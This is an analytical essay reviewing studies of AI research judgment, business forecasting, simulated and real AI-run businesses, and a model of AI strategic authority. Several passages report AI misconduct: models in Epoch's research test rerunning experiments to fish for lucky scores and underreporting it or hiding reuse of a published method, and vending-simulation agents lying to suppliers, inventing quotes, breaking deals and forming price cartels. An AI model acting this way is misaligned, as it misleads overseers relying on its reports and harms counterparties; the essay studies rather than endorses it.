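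The models were worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from luck. The strongest experts began by repeating the same run to see how much the score varied, and later ignored any gain smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. But models are getting better at predicting the results of experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn described an experiment and gave the scores of earlier ones, the best models' errors were about halfway between the error from simply guessing the last score again and the lowest error that random variation allows. A researcher who can predict a result doesn't have to run the experiment, so this part of taste does reduce to prediction.

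### Replaying decisions that went wrong

Real research sessions are less tidy than benchmark tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test based on sessions from January to March 2026 in which the company's researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher took a detour before getting back on track. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked each what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better.

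Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51 percent of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64 percent in April 2026. Anthropic had picked these moments because the researcher's choice was poor, so almost any sensible alternative had a good chance of winning. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20 percent of the time, according to Anthropic's footnotes. The real mix of good and poor choices is unknown, but if they were equally common, a model that won 64 percent of comparisons against the poor choices and 20 percent against the good ones would win 42 percent overall.

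The judging may have favoured the models too. The judge knew that the researcher's step had led to a detour, but nobody had tried the model's step, which might have led to a worse one. Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* also reports that small changes to the set-up can produce very different verdicts on novelty from model judges. The rise from 51 to 64 percent is better evidence than either figure alone, because both figures come from the same moments and the same kind of judge. It suggests that newer models are better at spotting a way out of a dead end.

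### Choosing the question

In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) tested AI models separately on choosing a research question and designing a study. The adviser is Jim Snyder, a leading scholar of American politics who taught Hall. Hall and Myers gave 19 models from OpenAI and Anthropic summaries of 22 of Snyder's papers as examples of good taste, and asked each model for 15 proposals for studies of cause and effect in American politics. AI models and doctoral students who did not know Snyder's work well then compared a model's proposal with a shortened version of one of his highly cited papers, without knowing which was which. They judged which design would answer its own question more convincingly, and which study would teach more about something important if nobody knew the answer yet.

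Older models usually proposed crude designs, such as comparing states that had adopted a policy with states that had not, which may differ in many other ways. GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's only 9 percent of the time. The models of 2026 looked for natural experiments, in which something close to chance has already divided similar people or places into groups, as when a handful of votes decides an election. 杨 (2026), in *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化*, a report for the Chinese news site DoNews, found that the designs of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra won 93 percent of the time, but that only Claude Fable 5.1 clearly beat Snyder on the choice of question. No OpenAI model won half of those comparisons, and Astra did worse than some less advanced models.

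The comparison probably makes the models look better at designing studies, and worse at choosing questions, than they are. Snyder had to find data that existed and finish the study, while a proposal can rely on records that nobody kept. Some of his papers are also decades old, and methods have improved since. His questions, however, came from papers that others in the field had already valued enough to cite. Comparing the models' proposals with Snyder's unpublished ideas would be fairer, and Hall and Myers say they would like to try it.

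A more basic problem is that the human graders did not consistently agree about which questions were better. Hall and Myers wonder whether the quality of a political science question is a real target, or whether people value a question partly because a person asked it. Because the grading was blind, the second possibility could explain the results only if graders could tell which proposals came from models. Disagreement alone can't explain the results either, because random verdicts would give every model about 50 percent. The graders must have shared some preference, though the AI graders may account for most of it.

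In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) evaluated AI research proposals against what a research community went on to publish, instead of asking graders which question was best. They gave AI agents the literature of four areas of AI research up to the end of 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals, and compared them with papers that people in the same areas published between January and August 2026. Language models summarised each document's problem, motivation, approach, research plan and type of contribution, and judged which of these matched. Rare kinds of match, such as a shared research plan, counted for more than common ones.

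By this measure, people's papers matched one another at a rate of only 11 to 14 percent, depending on the area. The AI proposals averaged 18 percent of that rate, and 26 percent of the human level in the earlier work they cited. Writing up to 17 times as many proposals did not close the gap. None of the six models was among the strongest available, so the best ones might do better.

One of the human papers concerned language models that use only some of their parts, called experts, for each token. Fetching experts from slower memory wastes time. The paper's solution was to train the model to favour experts it had used recently. One AI proposal was to leave the model unchanged and try to predict which experts it would need next. The same AI also wrote a proposal that closely matched the human solution.

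Zhong and colleagues' detailed results for two models show weakness in choosing both problems and approaches. Their own conclusion is that models can find the problems a community works on but seldom arrive at its approaches, which would be nearly the opposite of what Hall and Myers found. But one of the two models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, seldom found either. In machine learning systems research, its proposals matched the problems of less than 2 percent of the human papers, while other human papers matched 28 percent. The other model, Llama 4 Scout, reached roughly a third of the human level on both problems and approaches. In *TASTE*, from Anthropic's fellows programme, models also did worse than experts at choosing between AI safety proposals.

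Scientists seem to make much of the choice of what to study themselves. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied over half a million messages from 1,819 academics who use ChatGPT. They often asked the model what to investigate when exploring a field, but when working on a specific research question, they typically supplied the question or idea and asked the model to refine or evaluate it. This may be because of how they judge the model's ability, or simply because people enjoy choosing what to study.

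### Whether matching the field rewards consensus

IdeaTaste rewards a model for anticipating what other people will do and gives no credit for an idea that nobody takes up until 2031. Most papers that appeared in early 2026 must have come from work under way in 2025, so a perfect score would partly mean that the model had predicted research already in progress.

However, the measure rewards more than the majority view. Every human paper counts equally, including the eccentric ones, and a model that proposed only fashionable ideas would miss most of them. A model also gets no credit for repeating an idea it has already matched.

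Zhong and colleagues checked whether the unmatched proposals were good ideas that people had overlooked. Eleven reviewers rated 192 documents, half of them AI proposals and half human papers, without knowing the source. The AI proposals averaged 50 out of 100 for expected success, and the human papers averaged 71. Proposals that matched a human paper scored 54, and unmatched ones scored 47. The team concluded that the unmatched proposals were weaker directions rather than missed opportunities.

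That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Reviewers' overall ratings were only slightly lower for the unmatched proposals (38) than for the matched ones (39). They also recognised 86 percent of the AI proposals as written by AI, which may have lowered their marks. The papers had an advantage too, since people are more likely to publish projects that worked. And a reviewer's estimate of success is itself an expert opinion.

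The models that matched more of the field's ideas did not necessarily write better proposals. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas but received the lowest overall rating, 22.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched very few and received the highest model rating, 46.9, close to the human papers' 49.5. A company that chose an AI adviser for its skill at anticipating the industry could easily pick the wrong one. A better test of overlooked ideas would be to keep the unmatched proposals and check in five years which ones people had taken up.

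### Whole projects

In a complete project, someone also has to notice when an idea has failed and decide when the work is finished. Anthropic reports one success from April 2026, in which its agents studied whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The expected scores ranged from what the weak model could achieve alone to what the strong model achieved when trained on correct answers. In about a week, two human researchers closed 23 percent of that gap, and the agents closed 97 percent.

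The agents spent a combined 800 hours and about $18,000 of computing on the problem. That is roughly ten times the two people's working hours, assuming they worked an ordinary week. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models. People had chosen the problem and decided how to score it, but the agents designed every experiment themselves.

Other projects went badly. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a new method for the later stages of training a language model. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. Epoch compared their results with those of a recent paper's method, which neither model had seen. In that method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the paper's gain.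 The figure fell to 15 percent after Epoch excluded improvements that broke the spirit of the task and accounted for slower training. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

Both models also made their results look better than they were. When they made no progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored higher by luck. Fable 5's notes describe the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentions them only in passing. A manager who let such a system run a pilot project and report on it would have to check the figures.

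The test covers only one invention, and Epoch chose a paper that had succeeded. Many human teams with the same budget would probably have failed to match it. The newer models' results are more revealing because their training data probably included the paper. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the published method, without disclosing that it had done so. Fable 5.1 also tried the method but gave it up after several bad results. It mistook early trouble with a good idea for failure, as an investor would have done by closing TSMC in 1990.

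In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two papers instead of a score to raise. Researchers had submitted the papers to a leading AI conference but not yet published them. According to a summary in MINT's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), the agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing. They completed the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The original researchers gave the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, which are clear rejections. The agents misjudged what was good enough to publish, were bad at backing out of failing approaches, lost track of their resources and drifted from their instructions. When they found a flaw in a study's design, their fixes were unimaginative. A second system, based on GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in the same ways.

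Two projects are a small sample, and the judges, who had spent months on the same questions, may have preferred their own answers. Still, scores this low are hard to attribute to that preference.

### What separates the successes from the failures

The agents succeeded where they could see a score as they worked and failed where they could not. The important exception is Epoch's models, which failed despite having a clear score. One difference is that the successful attempts on TasteVal mostly combined known techniques, each of which could raise the score a little. Epoch compared its models with a method that was new to them, and small changes to older methods did not come close to matching it.

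AI can still invent, since the mathematical proofs of 2026 contained new constructions. But a proof checker gives the same result every time, while the score of a training run varies by chance. A model can therefore conclude that a useless method works, or abandon a good one after an unlucky start. The models in TasteVal and in Epoch's test both handled this variation badly. This weakness may be fairly ordinary, since the remedy is to repeat experiments and set stopping rules in advance. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran, it often wrote down its predictions and the conditions for stopping. Its multiplier rose by about 38 percent, though that could also be chance.

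Kirgis's agents faced a harder problem, because repeating their runs could not have shown whether their papers were worth publishing. They needed to judge what other researchers would find convincing and important. Models also did worst on this kind of judgment in Hall and Myers's test, and the human graders could not agree on it.

### How far a company resembles a laboratory

Anthropic argues that AI's weakness in choosing research questions may matter less than it seems, because most progress in AI research comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. In its view, the field rarely advances through flashes of insight, and people spend only a small share of their effort on setting the direction. Anthropic sells the models that would do this work, but it also says people still have the advantage in choosing which problems matter.

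The argument applies only partly to companies. TSMC started well behind the leaders and caught up through years of the kind of steady improvement that Anthropic describes. But a firm can improve its product every month and still be in the wrong business, so the small share of effort that goes into choosing the business can determine the value of the rest.

Unpopular ideas are also easier to test in research than in business. A scientist whose colleagues think she is wrong can often run an experiment and show them the result. If it fails, she has lost some time, and other people in her field are trying other ideas anyway. Morris Chang could not show that his foundry would find customers until he had built it. A company may not survive one bad bet of that kind, while a field of science can survive many bad questions. Rivals' predictions can also change business outcomes, such as the price of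 a patent, but they don't change how a chemical reaction turns out.

The resemblance is closest when a company can proceed in stages. The battery maker that builds a small plant before a large one has to decide which customers to approach first, what to measure and when to stop. These decisions are much like choosing experiments, and a system that does well on TasteVal might help with them if someone checks its reports. Deciding to make a new kind of battery is more like choosing a research question. The research evidence on that is both weaker and less favourable to AI, because nearly all the available measures depend on what other experts think or do.

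## AI in business forecasting, planning and management

In business, customers can provide a measure that doesn't depend on what experts think. On the crowdfunding website Kickstarter, entrepreneurs describe products they want to make and members of the public pledge money towards them, so this measure is available within weeks. Csaszar and colleagues used live Kickstarter campaigns to compare the strategic foresight of people and language models, meaning how accurately they predict uncertain business outcomes.

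### The Kickstarter tournament

The researchers chose 30 American technology projects that had launched after the models' training data ended. They had GPT-5 turn each campaign page into an anonymous summary of about 500 words that covered the product, team and risks but left out the money raised so far. People and models worked from the same summaries over three days in autumn 2025, and the researchers publicly archived the forecasts before they knew the results.

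Each of 19 models compared 30 projects in pairs and picked the project in each pair that it expected to raise more money. It judged each pair twice, reversing the order of the summaries in case that affected its choice, for a total of 870 comparisons. The model's ranking ordered the projects by number of wins. A group of 346 managers made three comparisons each, together covering the same 870, and their choices produced one joint ranking. Three investors with MBA training each ranked all 30 projects on paper while being filmed, so that they could not use AI.

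The main measure was Spearman's rank correlation, which shows how closely a predicted order matches the real one. If *d* is the difference between a project's predicted and actual place, and *n* is the number of projects, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

A perfect order scores 1, a fully reversed one scores −1, and random orders average 0. Suppose a forecaster ranks five projects correctly but swaps the top two and the bottom two. Four projects are each one place out, so the squared differences add up to 4 and her score is 1 − (6 × 4)/120, or 0.8. Squaring the differences makes one large mistake count for more than several small ones that add up to the same distance.

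| Ranking by | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order | Share of the top five's money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (best model) | 0.74 | 79% | over 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| 346 managers jointly | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% | under 50% |
| Random order | 0 | 50% | 19% |

The last column takes what a forecaster's five favourites raised and divides it by what the five most successful projects raised.

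Gemini was the best of 19 models, so its score probably owes a little to luck, and its lead over the best investor was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.063). However, the 19 models averaged 0.51, which was still slightly better than the best of the three investors. The researchers repeated the test on another 26 projects, without human forecasters. The scores were somewhat lower, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and the GPT-5 models were again among the strongest.

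The managers ranked the projects poorly overall, but their five favourites did very well because they included two products, a ring for controlling a computer and a modular vacuum cleaner, that raised 69 percent of all the money. Most of the managers' mistakes were among projects that raised little. The best investor ranked the whole field better, but that investor's top five had a 50 percent share of the money, so it must have missed one of the two big successes. For someone with money to invest, that one mistake would outweigh many correctly ordered pairs.

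Part of the task may have been fairly simple, because physical products usually raised more than software. Thirteen of the projects were physical products and 17 were apps, websites or other software, and the physical product raised more in 192 of the 221 pairs that mixed the two. Someone who always picked the physical product, and guessed at random when both projects were of the same kind, would have put about 69 percent of all pairs in the right order, slightly more than the best investor. This rule is easy to find in hindsight, but a model trained on accounts of thousands of earlier campaigns could well have learned it beforehand. Gemini ordered 79 percent of the pairs correctly, which suggests that it used more than this rule.

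Csaszar and colleagues also found that models with higher scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, tended to forecast better, while scores for general knowledge and programming had no clear relationship with forecasting. This is some evidence that skill at questions with checkable answers carries over to business forecasts, though the exam scores accounted for only about a third of the variation between models. Anthropic's Claude models were among the leaders on most tests at the time but ranked near the bottom of the models in forecasting.

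### Combining people with models

Adding human judgment made Gemini's ranking less accurate. When the researchers combined it with the best investor's ranking, the correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.67. Combining everybody's rankings also did worse than Gemini alone. The researchers warn of an "augmentation trap", in which a company lets a person overrule a better forecaster and makes worse decisions as a result.

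They merged finished rankings, though, so investors had no chance to question a model's reasoning or point out what it had missed. A company also couldn't have known in advance that Gemini would be the best of the 19. If it had relied on one model, it might have picked a weak one. Averaging several forecasts gives some protection against that.

How people work with a model may matter more than whether they use one. Csaszar and colleagues describe an experiment by Camuffo and co-authors in which people either examined the system's answers critically or simply accepted them, depending on whether it was a general chatbot or an assistant that guided them through the task. In another study they cite, using a model changed how broadly and deeply people thought about a strategic decision but did not necessarily make their predictions more accurate.

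### What the money raised measures

The tournament tested forecasting, which is one part of judging options. The researchers chose the 30 projects, and the entrepreneurs had already framed the problems and designed the products. Success was measured by the amount of money raised.

The amount a crowdfunding campaign raises shows how many people liked a description enough to pay within a few weeks. Predicting it requires knowing what a crowd already wants, and a model trained on the writing of millions of people should be good at that. But a non-consensus strategy often depends on people who don't want the product yet. Morris Chang's foundry would have raised little this way in 1986. A campaign can also raise a lot of money for a product that never becomes a business.

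The share of pairs that Gemini ranked correctly was 23 percentage points higher than the managers' share, so it must have been right in most of the pairs where they disagreed. But the managers did barely better than chance, and beating them is much easier than beating informed people whose expectations have already set a price.

Csaszar and colleagues accept most of these limits. They compare their result to the computer Deep Blue's 1997 win over the world chess champion, but claim only that a similar moment for strategy no longer looks distant. They also acknowledge that critics such as Felin and Holweg could be right about theory-building, because ranking Kickstarter projects may not require much of it.

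### Plans that readers liked

Earlier experiments used models that are now several generations old, and most measured opinions instead of results. Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, tested how well AI generates options. They took ten plans that entrepreneurs had submitted to a European startup accelerator, which had accepted five of them. They gave GPT-3.5 each entrepreneur's description of the problem, and it wrote the rest of the plan, including the solution, the market and how to reach customers. 250 people with investment experience rated the plans, each seeing either the entrepreneur's version or the model's. The researchers had corrected the language in the entrepreneurs' versions so that mistakes would not affect the ratings.

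GPT-3.5's plans scored 0.14 standard deviations higher, enough to move a plan from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. They had an advantage only over the five plans that the accelerator had rejected, not over the five it had accepted. The model could therefore improve on weak plans and match good ones, but in every case a person had found the problem to be solved.

The same paper tested evaluation by having the model score 138 plans from a business school competition. Its scores correlated at 0.52 with those of the investors who judged the competition. The model and the investors agreed most about finances (0.57) and least about how innovative the idea was (0.21). Innovation matters most for a non-consensus plan, but the study can't show whether the model or the investors judged it better, because nobody compared either set of scores with how the startups did.

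In 2025 Doshi and co-authors asked groups of AI models to compare 60 startup ideas written by GPT-4, and then 60 real plans from a university competition. According to *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (Allen and McDonald, 2026), single evaluations were often inconsistent and biased, but rankings that combined many evaluations across models, prompts and assigned roles resembled those of human experts. This study, too, measured agreement with experts rather than how well the rankings predicted which businesses would succeed.

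A 2023 experiment at the Boston Consulting Group shows how a board that reads only consultants' write-ups can prefer advice that is more often wrong. Allen and McDonald report that the experiment involved 758 consultants and gave some of them access to GPT-4. On tasks that suited the model, it raised the quality of their work by more than 40 percent and cut the time they needed by more than 25 percent. Another task, a business case outside the model's range, required consultants to interpret messy information about one firm. On that case, consultants using GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right recommendation, yet they finished faster and graders rated the quality of their write-ups higher.

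GPT-4's weaknesses in 2023 are a poor guide to the limits of models in late 2026. The Kickstarter results suggest that models have since become good at a kind of evaluation in which GPT-3.5 had been shown only to agree with investors. Csaszar and colleagues also cite a 2026 study in which models were better than people at choosing the analogy that truly matched a strategic problem over tempting alternatives. But better models also write more persuasively, so their plans could still look better than they are.

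### Managing a simulated battery company

A manager has to deal with the results of earlier decisions and adjust, unlike someone who makes a single decision in writing or rating a plan. To test how models handle this, Allen and McDonald put 34 of them in charge of a simulated battery company for eight years. Each year the manager sets prices, forecasts sales and divides a limited research budget between an established battery, which brings in about 80 percent of revenue at the start, and a new technology, which brings in the rest. Around the fourth year, cheap foreign competition cuts into sales of the established battery. The new technology needs several years of steady research before it can compete, but its sales may then grow very fast. A manager who misses the sales forecasts too badly, or loses money three years in a row, is fired.

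Business schools have long used this exercise, so the models' training data might have included ways to win it. When Allen and McDonald asked six models about the exercise by name, four gave detailed descriptions. They therefore renamed the company, its products and its markets, and none of the six could then provide any useful information about the exercise.

The overall score is an average of total profit, total revenue and the new technology's revenue in the final year, each scaled from the worst run to the best. The researchers compared the models' scores with those of 249 MBA students on their first attempts. GPT-3.5 did much worse than the average student, but by early 2025 several models did better than the average student, led by OpenAI's small o3-mini. But GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and other leading models from later in 2025 scored below the students, even though they were better at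 science questions and conversation.

These newer models made high profits from the old battery and neglected the new technology. GPT-5 stopped research on it because of "long lead times and poor fit with current market requirements". Sceptics of Chang's foundry gave a similar reason.

The models might have had a different goal, since the instructions did not specify whether to aim for profit or growth. On profit alone, GPT-5 did well. Choosing between the two is judgment in the narrow sense, and the overall score reflects the researchers' own choice. To check whether the models had misunderstood the goal, Allen and McDonald ran the test again with instructions that emphasised the new technology. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved only slightly, so misunderstanding can't be the whole explanation. The smaller models that had done best now spent too much on the new technology and lost their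 jobs early.

A more serious limit is that the simulation's designers decided that the new technology could succeed. The simulation teaches a well-known lesson, that established firms fail when they neglect technologies that look unattractive at first, and the students were taking a course that covered it. If the new technology had never become good enough, GPT-5's cautious strategy would have won. The exercise therefore tests whether a manager can balance an old business against a promising new one over several years, but not whether the manager can tell a promising technology from a hopeless one, which is the harder part of a non-consensus bet.

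### A simulated chief executive

*Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (Dai, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examines how models handle conflicting advice. A model playing the chief executive has to move money between a company's business units after considering what the heads of finance, technology, operations and marketing want, each of whom has some information the others lack. Fixed rules then score the plan out of 100 on several dimensions, including whether it respects the company's constraints and whether its boldness suits the situation.

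The five models scored 79 to 93 for keeping to the constraints but only 58 to 70 for boldness. Typical failures were siding with one adviser, choosing the safe option in ambiguous situations, and ignoring the results of earlier decisions. Models that engaged more with the conflicting advice also tended to act less decisively.

The evidence is thin because all five models were small or old, each attempted the 13 scenarios only once, and no people took the test. Two of the three weakest models overall did best on the scenarios with the sharpest conflicts, which suggests that luck strongly affected the detailed scores. The researchers also set the right amount of boldness themselves, usually as a range of acceptable plans. Still, the battery simulation showed a similar shift toward caution in much stronger models. If current models share this tendency, their advice will tend to go against non-consensus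 plans, whatever the plans' merits.

### A vending machine for a year

Andon Labs, an AI safety company, tests whether agents can keep a small business going for much longer. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the company's simulation, in which an agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year. The agent orders stock, sets prices, handles refunds and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom try to exploit it. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over five runs.

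TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports early 2026 scores of $8,017 for Claude Opus 4.6, $5,478 for Gemini 3 and $3,591 for GPT-5.2. In a summer 2026 test, three models ran competing machines on the same street. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Competition changes what a machine can earn, so comparing this balance with the earlier single-machine scores does not measure progress.

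Whether these are good scores depends on how well people would do. Andon Labs estimates that a strong strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, nearly eight times what Opus 4.6 made, but nobody has shown that ordinary shopkeepers would come close to that. IntuitionLabs reports a human baseline of only $844 on the original, simpler version of the test, and the leading models of the time far exceeded it. A fair comparison would need experienced people to run the newer simulation under the same conditions.

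The models' conduct is more worrying than their earnings. In the competition, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements and lied to suppliers. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes how Claude Fable 5 invented a lower quote from a rival supplier to get a better price. In other Andon Labs simulations, the same model formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

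Good conduct does not always cost money. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) cites a statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 with honest tactics in the competitive version of Vending-Bench in April. Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors but earned much less, according to Andon Labs' *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* (2026). The link digest Backlist says it earned less partly because it coped poorly with agents that worked against it.

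The score counts only the final balance, whereas a real company that fixed prices could face prosecution, and its suppliers would remember being lied to. A year is also short enough for an agent to cheat and finish before its reputation suffers, which a company following a ten-year plan cannot do. A high score is therefore good evidence that an agent can keep track of a business for a long time, but weak evidence that it should be put in charge of one.

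### Real shops

AI managers have had more trouble with real customers than with simulated ones. In mid-2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude run a small shop in a San Francisco office. Claude gave away too much in discounts and lost money at first. It also told customers that it would meet them in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

A later trial at the offices of the Wall Street Journal added a second agent as chief executive. The news site Futurism reports that the business started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and was soon ruined. Reporters had talked the AI into giving away its stock. The second agent did not prevent this, although a chief executive should check the shopkeeper's decisions.

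By 2026 Andon Labs had given an AI agent called Mona the lease of a café in Stockholm, a budget and full authority over operations. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) gave a favourable account after two weeks, but that is too short a time to tell regular customers from people drawn by the publicity around a café run by an AI.

Andon Market, a San Francisco shop with an AI manager and human staff, opened in April. In August the manager decided to fire an employee. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, calls the shop "AI-created" and sees no clear purpose in it except marketing for Andon Labs. In September a reporter from the local news site SFGATE found no customers, nothing useful to buy and a business losing money fast, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

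Many new shops run by people also lose money in their first months. Andon Labs did not open a second shop with the same budget and a human manager, so nobody can say how much of the loss was the AI's fault. The earlier office shops failed at ordinary tasks such as pricing and refusing requests, whereas visitors to Andon Market complained that they could not see why anyone would want the shop.

### Steps that nobody has tested

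Each of these experiments left an important part of setting a vision to people.

| Step | Closest test of AI | What people had already decided |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing and framing a problem | Andon Market | That the business would be a shop |
| Generating options | GPT-3.5's business plans | Which problem to solve |
| Judging options | Kickstarter tournament | The 30 options and what counted as success |
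| Committing money | Simulated battery company | The two technologies and the budget limit |
| Persuading others | Investors' ratings of written plans | Who would read the plan and what it would cover |
| Revising over time | Vending-Bench 2 | The type of business and the goal |

The evidence on framing is the weakest because it comes from a single shop, which proves almost nothing. A proper test would give a model a company's accounts, customer complaints and staff interviews, without a question, and see which decisions it identified for the company to make. Researchers could give experienced executives the same material. They would still have to judge which frame was better, but they could find out whether models identify problems that executives miss.

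Nobody has tested the steps in combination either. The models in the Kickstarter tournament evaluated products that people had designed. A model setting a company's direction would have to choose among its own ideas, and it might overrate them for the same reasons that it generated them. If it framed the problem badly, accurate forecasts about the options would not reveal the mistake. Good scores on the separate steps therefore don't show that a model could do the whole job.

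None of the experiments followed a model's unpopular choice long enough to see whether the market came to accept it. The longest real trial of an AI manager had lasted about five months when the reporter visited, and the battery simulation covers eight years in a few rounds of decisions. Six of the 30 Kickstarter projects raised less than $100, a clear rejection by the crowd. As a modest start, researchers could check in a few years whether any of those six had found customers and, if so, whether any model had ranked that project higher than the managers did.

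## Commitment, persuasion and accountability

A Kickstarter campaign can fail because nobody wants the product, or because people who do want it expect the campaign to fail and don't pledge. In the second case, a more convincing founder might have succeeded with the same product. A company's vision also depends on belief. People join the company, lend it money or build parts for it because they expect it to succeed, and doing so can make it succeed.

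Suppose 100 engineers in 1987 wanted to start chip-design firms, and Morris Chang's foundry needed 30 of them as customers to survive. Each would leave a salaried job only if she thought the foundry had at least an even chance of surviving. If they all put that chance at 60 percent, all 100 leave and the foundry survives. If they all put it at 40 percent, nobody leaves and it closes. In both cases, the engineers' shared expectation brings about the outcome they thought more likely.

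A forecaster could not predict the outcome without knowing what the engineers would come to believe, and a widely read forecast might itself determine it. An AI system could work out that both outcomes were possible and advise the founder to aim for the better one, but somebody would still have to convince the engineers. Belief could bring customers to the foundry but could not make the chips work. If there is no market, a persuasive leader increases the losses because more people follow.

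### When a second-best direction wins

The same problem arises inside a company. Suppose a battery maker's research, factory and sales departments must each plan for either home storage or electric trucks. The firm earns 100 million dollars if all three choose home storage and 80 million if all three choose trucks. If they choose different markets, their work does not fit together and the firm earns 20 million.

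An AI system correctly recommends home storage, but each department has only a 70 percent chance of following it. The plan earns 100 million if all three departments follow it and 20 million otherwise. If they decide independently, all three follow 34 percent of the time, and expected earnings are 0.343 × 100 + 0.657 × 20, or about 47 million. The chief executive prefers trucks, and each department is 95 percent likely to follow her. All three then follow 86 percent of the time, and expected earnings are about 71 million. The AI's better plan would match those expected earnings only if each department's chance of following it rose to about 86 percent.

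The chief executive could also adopt the AI's plan and announce it as her own. If the departments trusted her as much as before, expected earnings would be about 89 million, more than she or the AI could achieve alone. In this example, the AI's only weakness is that people don't follow it, and a person can make up for that without knowing more about batteries.

### Gans's model of an AI strategist

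Gans examines this problem formally in his thought experiment about an AI strategist. He follows Eric Van den Steen of Harvard in defining strategy as "the smallest set of choices to optimally guide other choices". The battery maker can announce just its market rather than a complete plan, and let each department work out what follows. An announced choice guides people only if it was uncertain beforehand, if they expect the company to stick to it, and if many other choices depend on it.

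In the model, three managers each make one decision. A decision earns money if it is the best choice on its own, and each pair of decisions earns more if the two fit together. When a manager can't both fit in with the others and make the choice she thinks best, she compares the value of fitting in with the value of that choice multiplied by her confidence that it is right. The strategist studies one decision, forms a view and announces it. A strategist with control can impose that view, while one with only influence needs the manager to accept it.

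Let *s* be the chance that the strategist's view is right, *m* the chance that the manager's is, and *a* the chance that the manager follows the strategist. The chance of a right decision is then:

- with control: s
- with influence: a × s + (1 − a) × m

Letting the AI make the decision instead of only advising the manager raises the chance of a right decision by (1 − a) × (s − m), where a is the share of the time the manager follows the AI, s is the AI's chance of being right and m is the manager's. In Gans's illustration of a supply-chain decision, s is 0.9, m is 0.8 and a is 0.85, so AI control raises the chance only from 0.885 to 0.9. In his illustration of entering a new market, s is 0.7, m is 0.6 and a is 0.4, so AI control raises the chance from 0.64 to 0.7, a gain four times as large.

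These figures illustrate Gans's main result, that AI needs less formal authority where its analysis is strongest. He assumes that an AI's confidence grows with the amount of relevant data, and that managers come to agree with it when they see its recommendations work. A human strategist's confidence comes more from experience, and agreement comes from shared culture and storytelling. Where data are very scarce, the AI has little to contribute even with full control. Authority is therefore most useful to it with an intermediate amount of data, when its analysis is valuable but managers don't yet agree with it.

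A strategist can also add value while knowing less than the managers, by making their decisions fit together. Gans describes a retail chain in which one manager picks the store format she thinks best, although it matters more that the format suits the markets the chain has chosen.

This model is hard to apply to a non-consensus vision. Informed managers will mostly disagree with such a vision, so control matters a great deal, but it improves the decision itself only if the strategist is more likely to be right than they are. If *s* is lower than *m*, the formula gives a negative number. A retailer can find out which is higher from past stock forecasts, but a board considering a new direction has hardly any such record, so it cannot tell whether managers are resisting an AI out of prejudice, which the AI would need authority to overcome, or for good reason. In a plainer early-2026 account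 of the model, Gans advises companies to keep people in charge of vision, brand and culture, and to use AI there as an adviser.

### Assumptions under strain

Part of that advice rests on the assumption that AI must persuade with data, while people can also use stories and analogies. Language models now produce stories and analogies easily, and investors liked even GPT-3.5's business plans. Gans also argues that people have the advantage where there is little precedent. That claim is harder to defend after AI's mathematical constructions of 2026, although there was a way to check those, which is not true of a new market.

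Gans may overestimate AI's ability to make credible commitments. He suggests that rivals would believe an AI's announcement about how much capacity it will build, because they would expect a rule-based system to stick to its rules. Current agents are less dependable than that, and some broke their word in the vending-machine competition. A company with a ten-year plan would also replace its model several times, and the next model might recommend something else. The board could bind itself with long contracts, but then people would be relying on the contracts rather than the AI.

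The model also equates confidence with accuracy. An AI that overstated its results, as the AI models in Epoch AI's research test did, could win agreement and authority it had not earned.

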